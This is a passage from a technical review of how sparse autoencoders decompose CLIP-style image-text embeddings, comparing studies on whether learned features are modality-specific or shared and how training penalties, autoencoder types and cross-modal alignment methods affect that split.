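A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but captioned photographs show many thousands of different things. If CLIP represents them with directions that overlap slightly, individual features could be either shared or modality-specific even where no pair of orthogonal subspaces separates the two kinds. Sparse autoencoders can find such features. In early results, nearly all of them appeared to activate on only one modality. Later studies applied other autoencoders to the same models and found many shared features, so part of the split comes from the choice of autoencoder.

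### Training on pooled embeddings

Training uses a pool of image and text embeddings, usually in equal numbers and without modality labels. For each embedding $x$, the autoencoder computes a long list of activations $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b_0)+b\big),\qquad \hat x=b_0+\sum_i z_i\,d_i .$$

The matrix $W$ produces one score per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and each remaining activation $z_i$ multiplies its feature's direction $d_i$. Training adjusts $W$, the directions and the constants $b$ and $b_0$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. With 4,096 features and $k=20$, each reconstruction $\hat x$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of 20 directions. The BatchTopK variant keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so one embedding can use 30 features and another only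 10.

This loss doesn't depend on modality, so researchers sort the features after training. The modality score defined earlier is the images' share of a feature's energy (its mean squared activation). Some papers use the mean activation without squaring, which gives less extreme scores. A feature that activates equally often on images and text, but always three times as strongly on images, scores 0.9 by energy and 0.75 by mean activation.

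### Features that activate on one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders on 600,000 COCO embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, an autoregressive image-text model. They report that almost all features are single-modality. For each model, they plotted a histogram of modality scores computed from mean activations. The highest peaks were at 0 and 1, with a smaller group near 0.5. When they weighted each feature by its activation, the two extremes dominated even more.

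In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder with 8,192 features on COCO embeddings from CLIP ViT-B/16 and ran it on 10,000 new image-text pairs. Of the features, 2,118 activated only on images, 652 only on text, 5,364 on both and 58 on neither. By this count, about two thirds of the active features are bimodal. For SigLIP 2, trained on a different set of captioned web images, the share was 46 per cent.

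Much of the disagreement probably comes from the criterion for calling a feature bimodal. Kaushik and colleagues counted a feature as active on a modality if it activated at least once. A feature that responds to a thousand pictures and one caption is bimodal by that rule but has a modality score near 1. Neither result fits a complete split, which Kaushik and colleagues define as a dictionary in which no image and text share a feature.

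The number of image-only features is also a poor measure of the size of an image-specific part of the space. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on SigLIP 2 from different random starts and matched their features as closely as possible. The mean similarity between matched directions was only 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 most active ones, which hold about 99 per cent of the total activation. The unstable remainder includes sensible but rare features, such as one for yaks. When the researchers varied the mixture of images and text from 5:1 to 1:5, the numbers of image and text features changed with it, while the most active features stayed much the same.

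If most features activate on one modality, something must still connect a picture to its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure the connection between features $i$ and $j$ with a bridge score,

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\,z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j),$$

where the average runs over matched pairs. The score is high if feature $i$ activates on pictures whose captions activate feature $j$ and the two features have similar directions. In one example, an image feature for surfboards has strong links to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. Such features are unimodal in activation, but the information they carry is cross-modal.

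The bridge scores of all pairs of features add up to the mean dot product of the autoencoder's reconstructions of matched embeddings, leaving out the constant $b_0$, so they show which features produce the similarity between pictures and captions. But the activations are not centered, so two features that activate on nearly everything can have a high bridge score without sharing any content. This matters in CLIP ViT-B/32, where the lengths and angles given earlier imply that the dot product of the mean image and mean text embeddings on COCO is about 0.15. That is half of the 0.30 typical of a matched pair, and it contributes equally to the similarity of mismatched pairs.

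### Single-modality features that don't point along the gap

Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether the features' directions distinguish images from text. They used each direction as a linear classifier, which predicts an embedding's modality from its component along that direction. Many of the most active features were almost perfect classifiers, but a substantial number of features, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, had an accuracy close to chance (50 per cent).

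A random direction in CLIP ViT-B/32's space would identify the modality about 67 per cent of the time, given a gap vector of length 0.82 and a variance of about 0.5 within each modality (and assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions). Features that identify it only about 50 per cent of the time must be unusually close to perpendicular to the gap, or lie along directions in which the embeddings vary more than usual.

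A feature can have such a direction and still activate on only one modality because of the selection step. For example, if that step keeps only scores of at least 0.115 in a batch, a feature that scores 0.12 on photographs of surfboards and 0.11 on captions about them will activate only on the photographs, although the scores hardly differ.

Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that features with near-chance accuracy probably encode meaning common to both modalities. The test can't establish that, because a purely image-specific direction, like the one for camera angle in the earlier example, can also give near-chance accuracy.

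### How reconstruction splits a shared concept

An autoencoder can put even perfectly shared content into single-modality features. In the construction from the first section, a picture and its caption differ only in the sign of the last coordinate. With $n$ concepts, one possible dictionary has a feature for each concept and one for each sign, so it has $n+2$ features and uses two at a time. Another has a feature for "concept $i$ in a picture" and one for "concept $i$ in a caption", so it has $2n$ features but uses only one at a time. If the limit is one active feature, only the second dictionary reconstructs the embeddings exactly, and all its features are single-modality. The two features for a concept then have the same cosine as a matched pair, only 0.30 in the earlier example, although the content has the same direction in both modalities. The constant $b_0$ can't prevent this, because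 it is the same for images and text.

Lee and colleagues prove a related result for concepts that have different directions in the two modalities. If concepts are very sparse and the dictionary has at least twice as many features as concepts, giving each direction its own feature, rather than merging a concept's two directions into one, minimizes the reconstruction error to leading order.

Kaushik and colleagues show that a completely split dictionary can be modified so that each image shares an active feature with its caption. Suppose the dictionary reconstructs $n$ pairs with $K$ active features per embedding, and every pair has a positive cosine. Then each pair must use at least one image feature and one text feature whose dot product is positive. One can rewrite that text feature as a part along the image feature plus a perpendicular remainder, and add the remainder to the dictionary.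 The image feature is then active for both the image and its caption. Repeating this for every pair adds up to $n$ features to the dictionary, with at most $K+1$ active per embedding.

With a million pairs, that could mean a million new features, so the theorem doesn't show that a compact shared dictionary exists. The proof also doesn't require the picture and caption to be related. Unrelated ones usually have positive cosines in CLIP too, so the proof would give them common features as well.

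The way an autoencoder selects features also affects their modality scores. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces TopK with matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. It picks the feature that best matches the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Standard autoencoders trained on CLIP embeddings of COCO again had modality scores clustered at the extremes. The matching-pursuit autoencoder had a much flatter distribution, with many features in the middle, although its loss did not reward sharing. Costa and colleagues suggest that the first steps account for modality-specific information and leave a remainder in which images and text look more alike. In the construction above, the autoencoder would first remove the modality coordinate and then encode the content with shared features.

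### Rewarding shared features

Dhimoïla and colleagues built on matching pursuit by adding an explicit preference for shared features. They argue that a preference of this kind is necessary because many different dictionaries can account for the same embeddings. In their model, a picture and its caption are both generated from a single sparse list of concept strengths. An autoencoder that recovered the list would give each shared concept the same activations in both modalities, and therefore the same energy, which is the basis of their Iso-Energy assumption. The assumption does not apply to content that only one modality expresses.

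The training loss doesn't compare energies directly. It rewards a picture and its caption for having similar lists of activations:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}-\beta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(z_i^{\text{img}},\,z_i^{\text{txt}}\big),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error and $N$ is the number of pairs in a batch. This is stricter than equal energy, because a feature has to activate on matching items and not just equally strongly on average. In another respect it is too lenient, since a feature that activates on every input earns the reward without carrying any information. In CLIP, the penalty had almost no effect for $\beta$ below $10^{-4}$, and above $10^{-3}$ such always-on features regularly appeared. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the largest $\beta$ that lowered the explained variance by less than 0.05, which was about $10^{-4}$. They report no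 always-on features at that setting.

They first tested the penalty on artificial embeddings with known features. Each embedding combined about 20 features, and the similarities of pairs resembled those of CLIP embeddings. The assumption held in one data set, where each shared concept had almost the same direction in both modalities (cosine 0.999). It failed in the other, where the cosine between the two directions was only 0.1 above the mean similarity of matched pairs, so roughly 0.4. Matching accuracy in the table is the mean cosine between the activations of true features and those of the learned features paired with them.

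| Artificial data | Distance from true directions, without → with penalty | Matching accuracy, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | 0.396 → 0.184 | 0.29 → 0.52 |
| Assumption fails | 0.197 → 0.185 | 0.83 → 0.81 |

The first row shows that an ordinary autoencoder can produce single-modality features even for concepts that share a direction. $R^2$, the share of variance the autoencoder explains, was at least 0.99 in every run, so reconstruction doesn't reveal the error. The penalty helped a great deal, but an accuracy of 0.52 is far from full recovery.

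In the second row the penalty made almost no difference, and Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that it doesn't create false bimodal features. But the shared concepts in that data set have the same strengths in a picture and its caption and differ only in direction. The picture and caption therefore share information even where the assumption supposedly fails, and the correct features are unimodal but carry cross-modal information.

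The two data sets are also extreme cases. Lee and colleagues analyzed a version of the penalty for a single concept whose image and text directions have cosine $r$. The best solution keeps two features until the weight of the penalty exceeds

$$\frac{2(1-r)}{1+r},$$

and then merges them into one feature halfway between the two directions. For $r=0.999$ the threshold is 0.001, so merging costs almost nothing, and for $r=0.4$ it is 0.86. (These values aren't directly comparable with $\beta$, because Lee and colleagues multiply the activations without first rescaling them.) Intermediate cases are where a penalty could plausibly do harm. In artificial data with $r=0.5$, Lee and colleagues found that a larger weight improved the match between the modalities but made the learned directions less accurate.

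### Results for six models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained autoencoders with and without the penalty on a million LAION pairs for each of six models. Each dictionary had eight times as many features as the embedding space has dimensions, with 20 active at a time. The main comparison uses $R^2$ and two other measures.

- **Alignment ratio.** This is the total bridge score of all pairs of features that include at least one bimodal feature, divided by the total for pairs in which both features are unimodal. A ratio above 1 means that bimodal features are involved in most of the similarity between pictures and captions.
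- **Modality-probe accuracy.** As in the test by Papadimitriou and colleagues, each feature's direction serves as a modality classifier. A unimodal feature scores its accuracy at identifying its own modality. A bimodal feature scores 1 if its accuracy is at chance and 0 if it separates the modalities perfectly. The final figure is an average weighted by energy.

The last column of the table gives the share of similarity that comes from pairs of unimodal features, calculated from the alignment ratio $\rho$ as $1/(1+\rho)$. All figures compare the autoencoder without the penalty to the one with it.

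| Model | $R^2$ | Probe accuracy | Alignment ratio | Increase in ratio | Similarity from unimodal pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859 → 0.837 | 0.847 → 0.915 | 0.33 → 4.23 | 12.9 times | 75 → 19 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793 → 0.787 | 0.843 → 0.868 | 1.57 → 4.09 | 2.6 times | 39 → 20 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.754 → 0.742 | 0.849 → 0.880 | 4.07 → 16.02 | 3.9 times | 20 → 6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.755 → 0.747 | 0.845 → 0.873 | 8.74 → 16.58 | 1.9 times | 10 → 6 |
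| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.788 → 0.784 | 0.897 → 0.899 | 1.37 → 2.18 | 1.6 times | 42 → 31 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.884 → 0.885 | 0.886 → 0.903 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 2.1 times | 58 → 40 |

The ratio increases by more than an order of magnitude only in CLIP ViT-B/32, although Dhimoïla and colleagues write that it does so across models. In SigLIP 2, pairs of unimodal features still account for 40 per cent of the similarity after training with the penalty, contrary to their statement that bimodal features "carry the entire cross-modal alignment signal". The remaining 60 per cent isn't purely bimodal, since a pair of one bimodal and one unimodal feature is counted as bimodal in the ratio.

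The similarity in this ratio includes a constant component that matched and mismatched pairs share. If an autoencoder moved that component from unimodal to bimodal features, the ratio would rise even though the autoencoder encoded content no differently. Centering the activations first would avoid this problem.

A third measure compares how image energy and text energy are distributed across the features. It is based on the way of rearranging the image energy to match the text energy that moves it the least total distance, where the distance between two features is one minus the cosine of their directions. The measure is the odds that the resulting match involves a bimodal feature, divided by the odds that energy belongs to one. The penalty raised this ratio in all six models, from 2.6 to 4.6 in CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 8.8 to 35 in SigLIP. Values above 1 are unsurprising, though, because energy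 on a bimodal feature can largely stay where it is, while energy on a unimodal feature has to move.

Probe accuracy is a less circular measure, because the penalty doesn't directly reward it. Features activate so rarely that making their activations match has little effect on how their directions classify all the other embeddings. Without the penalty, many unimodal features pointed toward the opposite modality. With it, these almost disappeared, so the penalty seems to have improved the organization of features in a way it didn't directly reward. Probe accuracy rose by 0.068 in CLIP ViT-B/32 but only 0.002 in SigLIP.

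### Does the penalty find the split or create it?

The penalty trains the autoencoder to produce matching activations, so a rise in the alignment ratio alone can't show that the shared features were in CLIP all along. Comparing reconstruction error doesn't settle the question either, because the autoencoders with and without the penalty are both reasonable descriptions of the same embeddings. Adding the penalty raises the unexplained variance for CLIP ViT-B/32 from 0.141 to 0.163, or by about a sixth, and in the other models the two versions are nearly equal.

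The best evidence that shared features don't depend on the penalty is Dhimoïla and colleagues' comparison of autoencoder types on CLIP ViT-B/32. With 64 times as many features as dimensions and 50 active at a time, a BatchTopK autoencoder without the penalty had an alignment ratio of 2.71, and the penalized one had 2.69, though the penalized one reconstructed the embeddings better ($R^2$ of 0.92 against 0.84). The comparison also makes the main result for CLIP less impressive. In the smaller setting of the main experiment, the penalized ratio of 4.23 was thirteen times that of plain matching pursuit, but plain matching pursuit had the lowest ratio of the five unpenalized types. The penalized ratio was only about twice that of the best unpenalized type, an ordinary TopK autoencoder, which reached 1.98.

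The low score for plain matching pursuit also seems to conflict with the many mixed features that Costa and colleagues found with it. The studies used different training data (LAION and COCO) and different measures. A feature can activate on both modalities without contributing much to the similarity of matched pairs.

The assumption did not make the solution more reproducible either, though one would expect it to if it singled out the true features. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained dictionaries on CLIP ViT-B/32 from different random starts and measured the average distance between them. With the penalty, this distance rose from 0.15 to 0.22, and from 0.26 to 0.32 in the larger setting.

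Tests on tasks outside the training objective are more informative, because false links between image and text features shouldn't help there. Kaushik and colleagues tried a different penalty on TopK autoencoders,

$$\sum_i\sqrt{\big(z_i^{\text{img}}\big)^2+\big(z_i^{\text{txt}}\big)^2}.$$

If a picture and its caption each have one activation of 1, the penalty is 2 when they use different features and 1.41 when they use the same one. During training, the same random selection of features was also hidden from both members of a pair. On COCO, the number of CLIP features active on both modalities rose from 5,364 to 6,909, and the number active only on images fell from 2,118 to 603.

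Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the new features corresponded usefully by classifying ImageNet pictures, comparing lists of activations instead of embeddings. For autoencoders trained on three million captioned web images, accuracy rose from 30.3 to 37.3 per cent, and on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from 65.7 to 84.2 per cent. These gains suggest that the penalty connects features that do correspond. Some of the improvement may instead come from replacing the common $b_0$ with a separate constant for each modality, which removes one incentive for features to split by modality. The original CLIP embeddings reach 68.6 per cent on ImageNet, so the activations still lose much of what makes matching possible.

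Lee and colleagues ran a similar test of both penalties on CLIP ViT-B/32, using TopK autoencoders. The penalty of Kaushik and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.7 to 26.6 per cent, but it also raised reconstruction error from 0.090 to 0.105. The penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues didn't help. Accuracy was 13.0 per cent, and recall at 1 from images to captions on COCO was 4.7 per cent, compared with 6.1 without the penalty, though results varied considerably between runs. Since this test didn't use matching pursuit, it doesn't refute the original results, but it suggests that they depend on the type of autoencoder.

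These results are consistent with the penalty helping to determine which of several possible descriptions of CLIP's embeddings the autoencoder learns. Pictures and captions vary together in CLIP independently of any autoencoder, but whether a common concept appears as one bimodal feature or two unimodal ones depends on the limit on active features, the selection method and the weight of the penalty. The proportion of shared features is therefore not a fixed property of CLIP. Training with shuffled captions would give a useful baseline, because any bimodal features that the penalty still produced could not reflect the content of matched pairs.

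### What single-modality features respond to

In the penalized autoencoders, most features are bimodal and have moderate energy, while a few unimodal features have very high energy. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that these few are nearly copies of one another. In one autoencoder, the high-energy text-only features have a mean cosine of 0.96 with each other and never activate together. Between them, they activate on 46 per cent of all inputs, and half of the inputs are text, so almost every caption activates exactly one of them. These features are slight variations on a single constant, the text offset, and the images have a similar group. This helps to explain why weighting features by activation makes the split look so extreme, since much of the weight belongs to the modality gap regardless of what the other features contain.

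The weaker unimodal features are more varied. Dhimoïla and colleagues looked at the inputs that activate them most. Some image-only features have no obvious meaning, and others respond to badly cropped pictures, electronic devices, covers and logos, sports, or famous people. Text-only features respond to news, traditional holidays, cover art, or strings of names. Bad cropping is plausibly specific to images, and strings of names to text. But captions often mention sports and famous people, and photographs show holidays. One text-only feature, for ink cartridges and birthdays, also activates weakly on similar pictures.

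Dhimoïla and colleagues believe such features carry modality-specific information. This is convincing for cropping, but a sports feature could equally be the image half of a shared concept whose text half has a different direction. It could also represent something about sports photographs that captions leave out, such as their framing. Lists of top examples can't distinguish these cases, because in both the feature responds to pictures of sports and to no captions.

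## Does the same concept point the same way in images and text?

Lee and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings to look for pairs of features that are the image and text versions of the same concept. Because the autoencoders were trained separately, any difference between the two directions for a concept could not come from image and text features competing within one dictionary.

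### Comparing separately learned directions

Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, with 8 active at a time. For every image feature and every text feature, Lee and colleagues computed the correlation between the image feature's activation on pictures and the text feature's activation on the matching captions. A high correlation suggests that both features respond to the same concept. They then measured the cosine distance between the two directions,

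$$d=1-\hat\phi_i\cdot\hat\psi_j,$$

which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

The comparison covered CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP (Meta's reconstruction of CLIP). In each model, more strongly correlated image and text features tended to have closer directions, but even the most strongly correlated pairs did not have distances concentrated near zero. Distances of about 0.5 were typical, and larger versions of the models showed the same pattern. In CLIP, for example, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, and a pair for policemen had a correlation of 0.63 and a distance of 0.50.

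Features can also activate together because they respond to different things that often occur together, such as bats and gloves. To check for this, Lee and colleagues used COCO's object annotations. For each of 65 categories, they found the image feature that best separated pictures with the object from pictures without it, and the text feature that best separated captions that mention the object from captions that don't. The mean cosine distance between the two features was 0.511, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.489 and an angle of about 61 degrees.

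These directions differ substantially, but they are much more closely aligned than random directions in 512 dimensions, whose cosines have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.044.

### How much of the distance is error?

Differences between training runs are one source of error. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that such inconsistency undermines the search for a definitive set of features. To find out how much this inconsistency matters here, Lee and colleagues trained two autoencoders per modality and compared all feature pairs with a correlation of at least 0.6.

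| Features compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image features from two runs | 0.168 |
| Text features from two runs | 0.170 |
| Image features with text features | 0.560 |
| The same, both among the 10 per cent most stable | about 0.34 |
| The same, both among the 5 per cent most stable | about 0.27 |

Random variation between runs explains only about a sixth of the 0.560 distance, assuming that errors in different runs are independent. If an estimated direction has cosine $r$ with the true one, two estimates of the same direction have a mean cosine of $r^2$, which is about 0.83 in both modalities. Errors of this size would shrink the cosine between an image direction and a text direction by the same factor, so the observed 0.44 corresponds to a true cosine of $0.44/0.83=0.53$ and a corrected distance of 0.47.

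This correction may be too small, because features are easier to match within a modality. Both image autoencoders receive the same embeddings, so many of their pairs above the threshold probably have correlations near 1, while image-text pairs may lie just above it. At a correlation of 0.67, two sets of activations share only 45 per cent of their variance, so the baseball features may differ in scope. For example, one might respond to players and the other to games. A fairer control would compare image-image, text-text and image-text pairs with equal correlations.

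Wrong matches also inflate the distance. When Lee and colleagues paired features by correlation across the whole dictionary, the pairing agreed with the features chosen from the annotations in only 29 of the 65 categories. Matching by annotation can also go wrong, because a dictionary of this size may contain several features for dogs, and the best one for pictures may not cover the same dogs as the best one for captions. If a fifth of the 65 pairs were unrelated and had a distance of 1, the remaining pairs would have a mean distance of 0.39, compared with 0.511 for all 65.

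The smaller distances among stable features could mean that their directions contain less error, but they could also reflect a real difference between common and rare concepts. If usually only one concept is active at a time, each concept adds to the mean similarity of matched pairs in proportion to

$$(\phi_i\cdot\psi_i)\,\mathbb E[z_i^2].$$

Training therefore benefits most from aligning frequent or strong concepts, as Lee and colleagues point out. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the most active features are also the most stable, so both explanations may apply. The most stable group contains only 4.2 per cent of the image-text pairs, and the distance of 0.27 shouldn't be taken as typical.

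The modality gap may also contribute to the distance. The autoencoder in Lee and colleagues' equations has no constant term, so its features must also reconstruct each modality's mean. Even if a concept has the same direction in both modalities, its learned directions will differ if each includes some of its modality's offset. Suppose the offsets point in opposite directions and account for a share $q$ of each learned direction's squared length. The cosine is then $(1-q)-q=1-2q$, so $q=0.26$ is enough for a distance of 0.511. A few always-active features could instead absorb the means and leave the others unaffected. Repeating the comparison on embeddings centered separately for each modality would show whether this happens.

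### When an autoencoder keeps two directions and when it merges them

Lee and colleagues also analyze what a single autoencoder does with a concept that has two directions. In Corollary 1, mentioned earlier, they show that a dictionary with room for every direction reconstructs best when it keeps them all separate. This is because very sparse concepts rarely occur together, so almost every nonzero embedding is a multiple of a single $\phi_i$ or $\psi_i$. A dictionary that contains all these directions reconstructs such an embedding exactly.

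Theorem 1 covers smaller dictionaries, in which some directions have to share a feature. Which ones merge depends on their angles and strengths, not on their meaning. For two equally strong directions with cosine $\rho$, the best shared feature lies halfway between them, and the total squared error is $1-\rho$ for activations of 1. Merging the image and text directions for dogs at $\rho=0.49$ gives an error of 0.51. If the image directions for dogs and wolves have a cosine of 0.8, merging those gives an error of only 0.20. An autoencoder short of one feature would therefore merge the image directions for dogs and wolves before it merged the image and text directions for dogs.

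Training penalties can merge a concept's image and text directions, but Lee and colleagues argue that this harms reconstruction. In their analysis, when the penalty from either Kaushik and colleagues or Dhimoïla and colleagues is strong enough to merge the directions, each modality loses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength, or 26 per cent at $\rho=0.489$. Above a further threshold, the penalty from Kaushik and colleagues stops the concept from activating any feature.

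In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CLIP ViT-B/32, Kaushik and colleagues' penalty raised the reconstruction error by about a sixth, while Dhimoïla and colleagues' penalty raised it by only about 1 per cent. The smaller increase is consistent with Dhimoïla and colleagues' statement that their method doesn't harm reconstruction, but it may only mean that the penalty was too weak to merge many directions in this autoencoder.

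### Matching features after training

Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two autoencoders separate and matching their features afterwards. They use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation on the training pairs, then renumber the text features so that each has the same index as its matching image feature. Renumbering doesn't change the features' directions, so it doesn't affect reconstruction.

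The test ranks pictures and captions by the cosine between their lists of activations. All methods have the same total number of parameters.

| Model and method | COCO recall at 1, image to text (%) | COCO recall at 1, text to image (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, one autoencoder | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| With the penalty of Kaushik and colleagues | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
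| Separate autoencoders, unmatched | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate autoencoders, matched | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, one autoencoder | 26.5 | 15.8 | 50.9 |
| With the penalty of Kaushik and colleagues | 23.7 | 13.1 | 53.9 |
| Separate autoencoders, matched | 27.4 | 18.1 | 42.4 |

For CLIP ViT-B/32, matching more than doubles recall, although the original embeddings reach about 50 per cent when retrieving captions for images. The matched features also work for editing embeddings. Lee and colleagues took a text feature for an object and added the direction of its matched image feature to a picture's embedding. This moved pictures of that object up the search results more than the other methods did.

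Kaushik and colleagues argue instead that a picture and its caption should activate the same dictionary directions. The results for OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 give this view some support. A single autoencoder without a penalty performs close to the matched pair in image-to-caption retrieval and clearly better on ImageNet. This agrees with Dhimoïla and colleagues' finding that bimodal features account for most of the image-text similarity in OpenCLIP even without a penalty. A common direction therefore seems to be a better approximation in some models than in others, although weak matching could also explain the matched pair's lower ImageNet score.

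Matching each image feature to one text feature is probably too rigid. In a single run on CLIP ViT-B/32, Lee and colleagues replaced one-to-one matching with an orthogonal map that can mix features, and image-to-caption recall rose from 18.7 to 25.5 per cent. One image feature may therefore correspond to a combination of several text features. If so, the distance to its single best match overstates how differently the two modalities represent the concept.

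### Two ways to get an angle of 61 degrees

Suppose the cosine of 0.489 is real and not an artifact of the autoencoders. It could arise because each direction has a common part and a modality-specific remainder:

$$\phi=0.70\,u+0.71\,r_I,\qquad \psi=0.70\,u+0.71\,r_T,$$

where $u$, $r_I$ and $r_T$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine is then $0.70^2=0.49$. This would fit Zhao's three orthogonal subspaces, with $u$ in the shared one and the remainders in the other two. But the remainder $r_I$ still represents dogs, which captions also mention. It would be shared information in an image-specific direction, and not information that only images contain.

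Alternatively, $\phi$ and $\psi$ could both lie in one shared subspace, with the text direction rotated by 61 degrees. Images and text would then use exactly the same dimensions, and there would be no modality-specific subspace at all. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Measurement | Common part plus remainders | Rotation in one subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an image direction's squared length inside the text subspace | 49 per cent | 100 per cent |
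| Effect of projecting both directions onto the shared subspace | They coincide | They stay 61 degrees apart |
| Similarity of "dog" in images to "wolf" in text, compared with the reverse | Equal | Can differ |

The most direct test is to project image directions onto the text subspace and measure the share of each that lies within it. Text embeddings vary at least a little in every dimension, so one would have to define the subspace by their leading directions of variation and report the result for many cut-offs. Text directions from a second training run would show how high the share can get, and random directions would show how high it gets by chance.

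The orthogonal Procrustes method, which finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to another, can also test whether a single rotation relates the two modalities. If one does, a $Q$ fitted on some concepts should also align concepts left out of the fit. Success would not rule out modality-specific remainders, so the projection test is still necessary. If the remainders have the same arrangement in both modalities, a $Q$ that leaves the shared subspace unchanged and maps the image-specific subspace onto the text-specific one also aligns every concept.

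In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) prove that if the dot products within one set differ from the corresponding ones within the other by a root mean square of at most $\delta$, some $Q$ brings the mean squared distance between partners down to at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. In 512 dimensions, the bound is $32\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the mean squared distance is at most 0.32, which means a mean cosine of at least 0.84 for vectors of length 1. If $\delta$ is 0.04, the bound is 1.28, only slightly below the 1.39 that CLIP's matched pairs on COCO have without rotation. The theorem is therefore useful only if the dot products among images are very similar to those among their captions, and the weak agreement between class rankings that Schrodi and colleagues found gives little reason to expect that.

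Maystre and colleagues also report that Procrustes alignment gives the best results on a benchmark for searching mixed collections of images and text. But a rotation can also bring the image and text means closer together, so this gain may come from closing the modality gap and isn't necessarily evidence that concept directions are rotated between images and text.

CLIP's loss gives a reason to doubt one simple form of the rotation account, in which every text direction is turned by the same angle $\theta$. If $w_i$ is the content of pair $i$, the similarity of image $i$ to text $j$ is

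$$\cos\theta\,(w_i\cdot w_j)+\sin\theta\,n_{ij},\qquad n_{ij}=-n_{ji}.$$

The extra term is zero for matched pairs. For mismatched pairs, it has opposite signs in the two halves of the loss. Because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, the average over both signs is never lower than the loss without the term. Rotating the text embeddings back and dividing the temperature by $\cos\theta$ therefore never raises the loss. Training could easily make this change, because a rotated text projection is just another matrix. Rotations that differ from concept to concept are harder to remove, and so are misalignments that rarely affect which caption scores highest.

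Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found a mismatch between image and text embeddings that rarely matters in ordinary training. They gave CLIP rendered images of two objects and asked it to choose between the right caption and one with the colors swapped, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for a red cube and a blue sphere. It chose correctly 56 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Yet linear classifiers could identify the color of a given object with 96 per cent accuracy from the image embeddings and 100 per cent from the text embeddings. As a control, they trained encoders to recognize the colors without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those embeddings still reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text, so the evidence that CLIP's embeddings link colors to objects is stronger for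 images.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear map with swapped captions and applied it to the text embeddings, which made much of this information usable for matching. This is evidence, obtained without an autoencoder, that images and text can encode the same information in different directions. The map can stretch directions as well as rotate them, so its success is consistent with either account of the 61 degrees.

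### What stays the same from one model to another

Gupta and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the angle between a concept's image and text directions stays similar from model to model, which would suggest that it isn't an accident of training. They compared three pairs of models: CLIP and a version trained on LAION-400M, CLIP and SigLIP, and CLIP and FLAVA (another image-text model). They centered each modality separately and used Procrustes to fit an orthogonal map $Q$ from one model's image embeddings to the other's. On photographs of pets, this raised the mean cosine between the two models' embeddings of the same image from nearly zero to between 0.8 and 0.9.

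The same $Q$ also greatly improved the alignment of the two models' text embeddings, although Gupta and colleagues had fitted it only on images. More flexible linear and non-linear maps fitted the images better but transferred poorly to text. $Q$ maps one model's embeddings to the other's, not images to text within a model. Because it transforms images and text in the same way, it preserves the angle between any image direction and any text direction. To the extent that a single $Q$ relates two models, a concept whose image and text directions are 61 degrees apart in one model should have them 61 degrees apart in the other.

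Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the stability of image-text angles, which they report are strongly preserved across versions of CLIP, unlike angles within a modality. This may be because CLIP's training loss compares only images with texts, as *Cross the Gap* (2025) emphasizes. Herzog and Wang reply that enough image-text similarities also determine the image-image ones.

The theorems of Gupta and colleagues also support that reply. If two models have exactly the same image-text similarities for a sufficiently varied set of inputs, one orthogonal map relates their embeddings, and that map also preserves every angle within a modality. Image-text angles can therefore be more stable than within-modality angles only when the agreement is approximate. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the similarities can then move an image embedding by up to $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$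 is the smallest singular value of the matrix of reference texts, so the models may place images quite differently in directions where the texts barely vary. The plotted contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula given for the within-modality comparison multiplies an image embedding from one model by an image embedding from another. Such products depend on how the two models' coordinate systems are rotated relative to each other.

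The models may also agree partly because their training data are related. Gupta and colleagues prove that ideal models trained on different collections have the same similarity scores up to a constant, provided that each collection's images were selected independently of its texts. LAION-400M violates this condition because its creators used CLIP to filter the image-text pairs. The model trained on it may therefore have inherited some of CLIP's geometry, including any mismatch between image and text directions.

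## What happens when the modality-specific part is removed?

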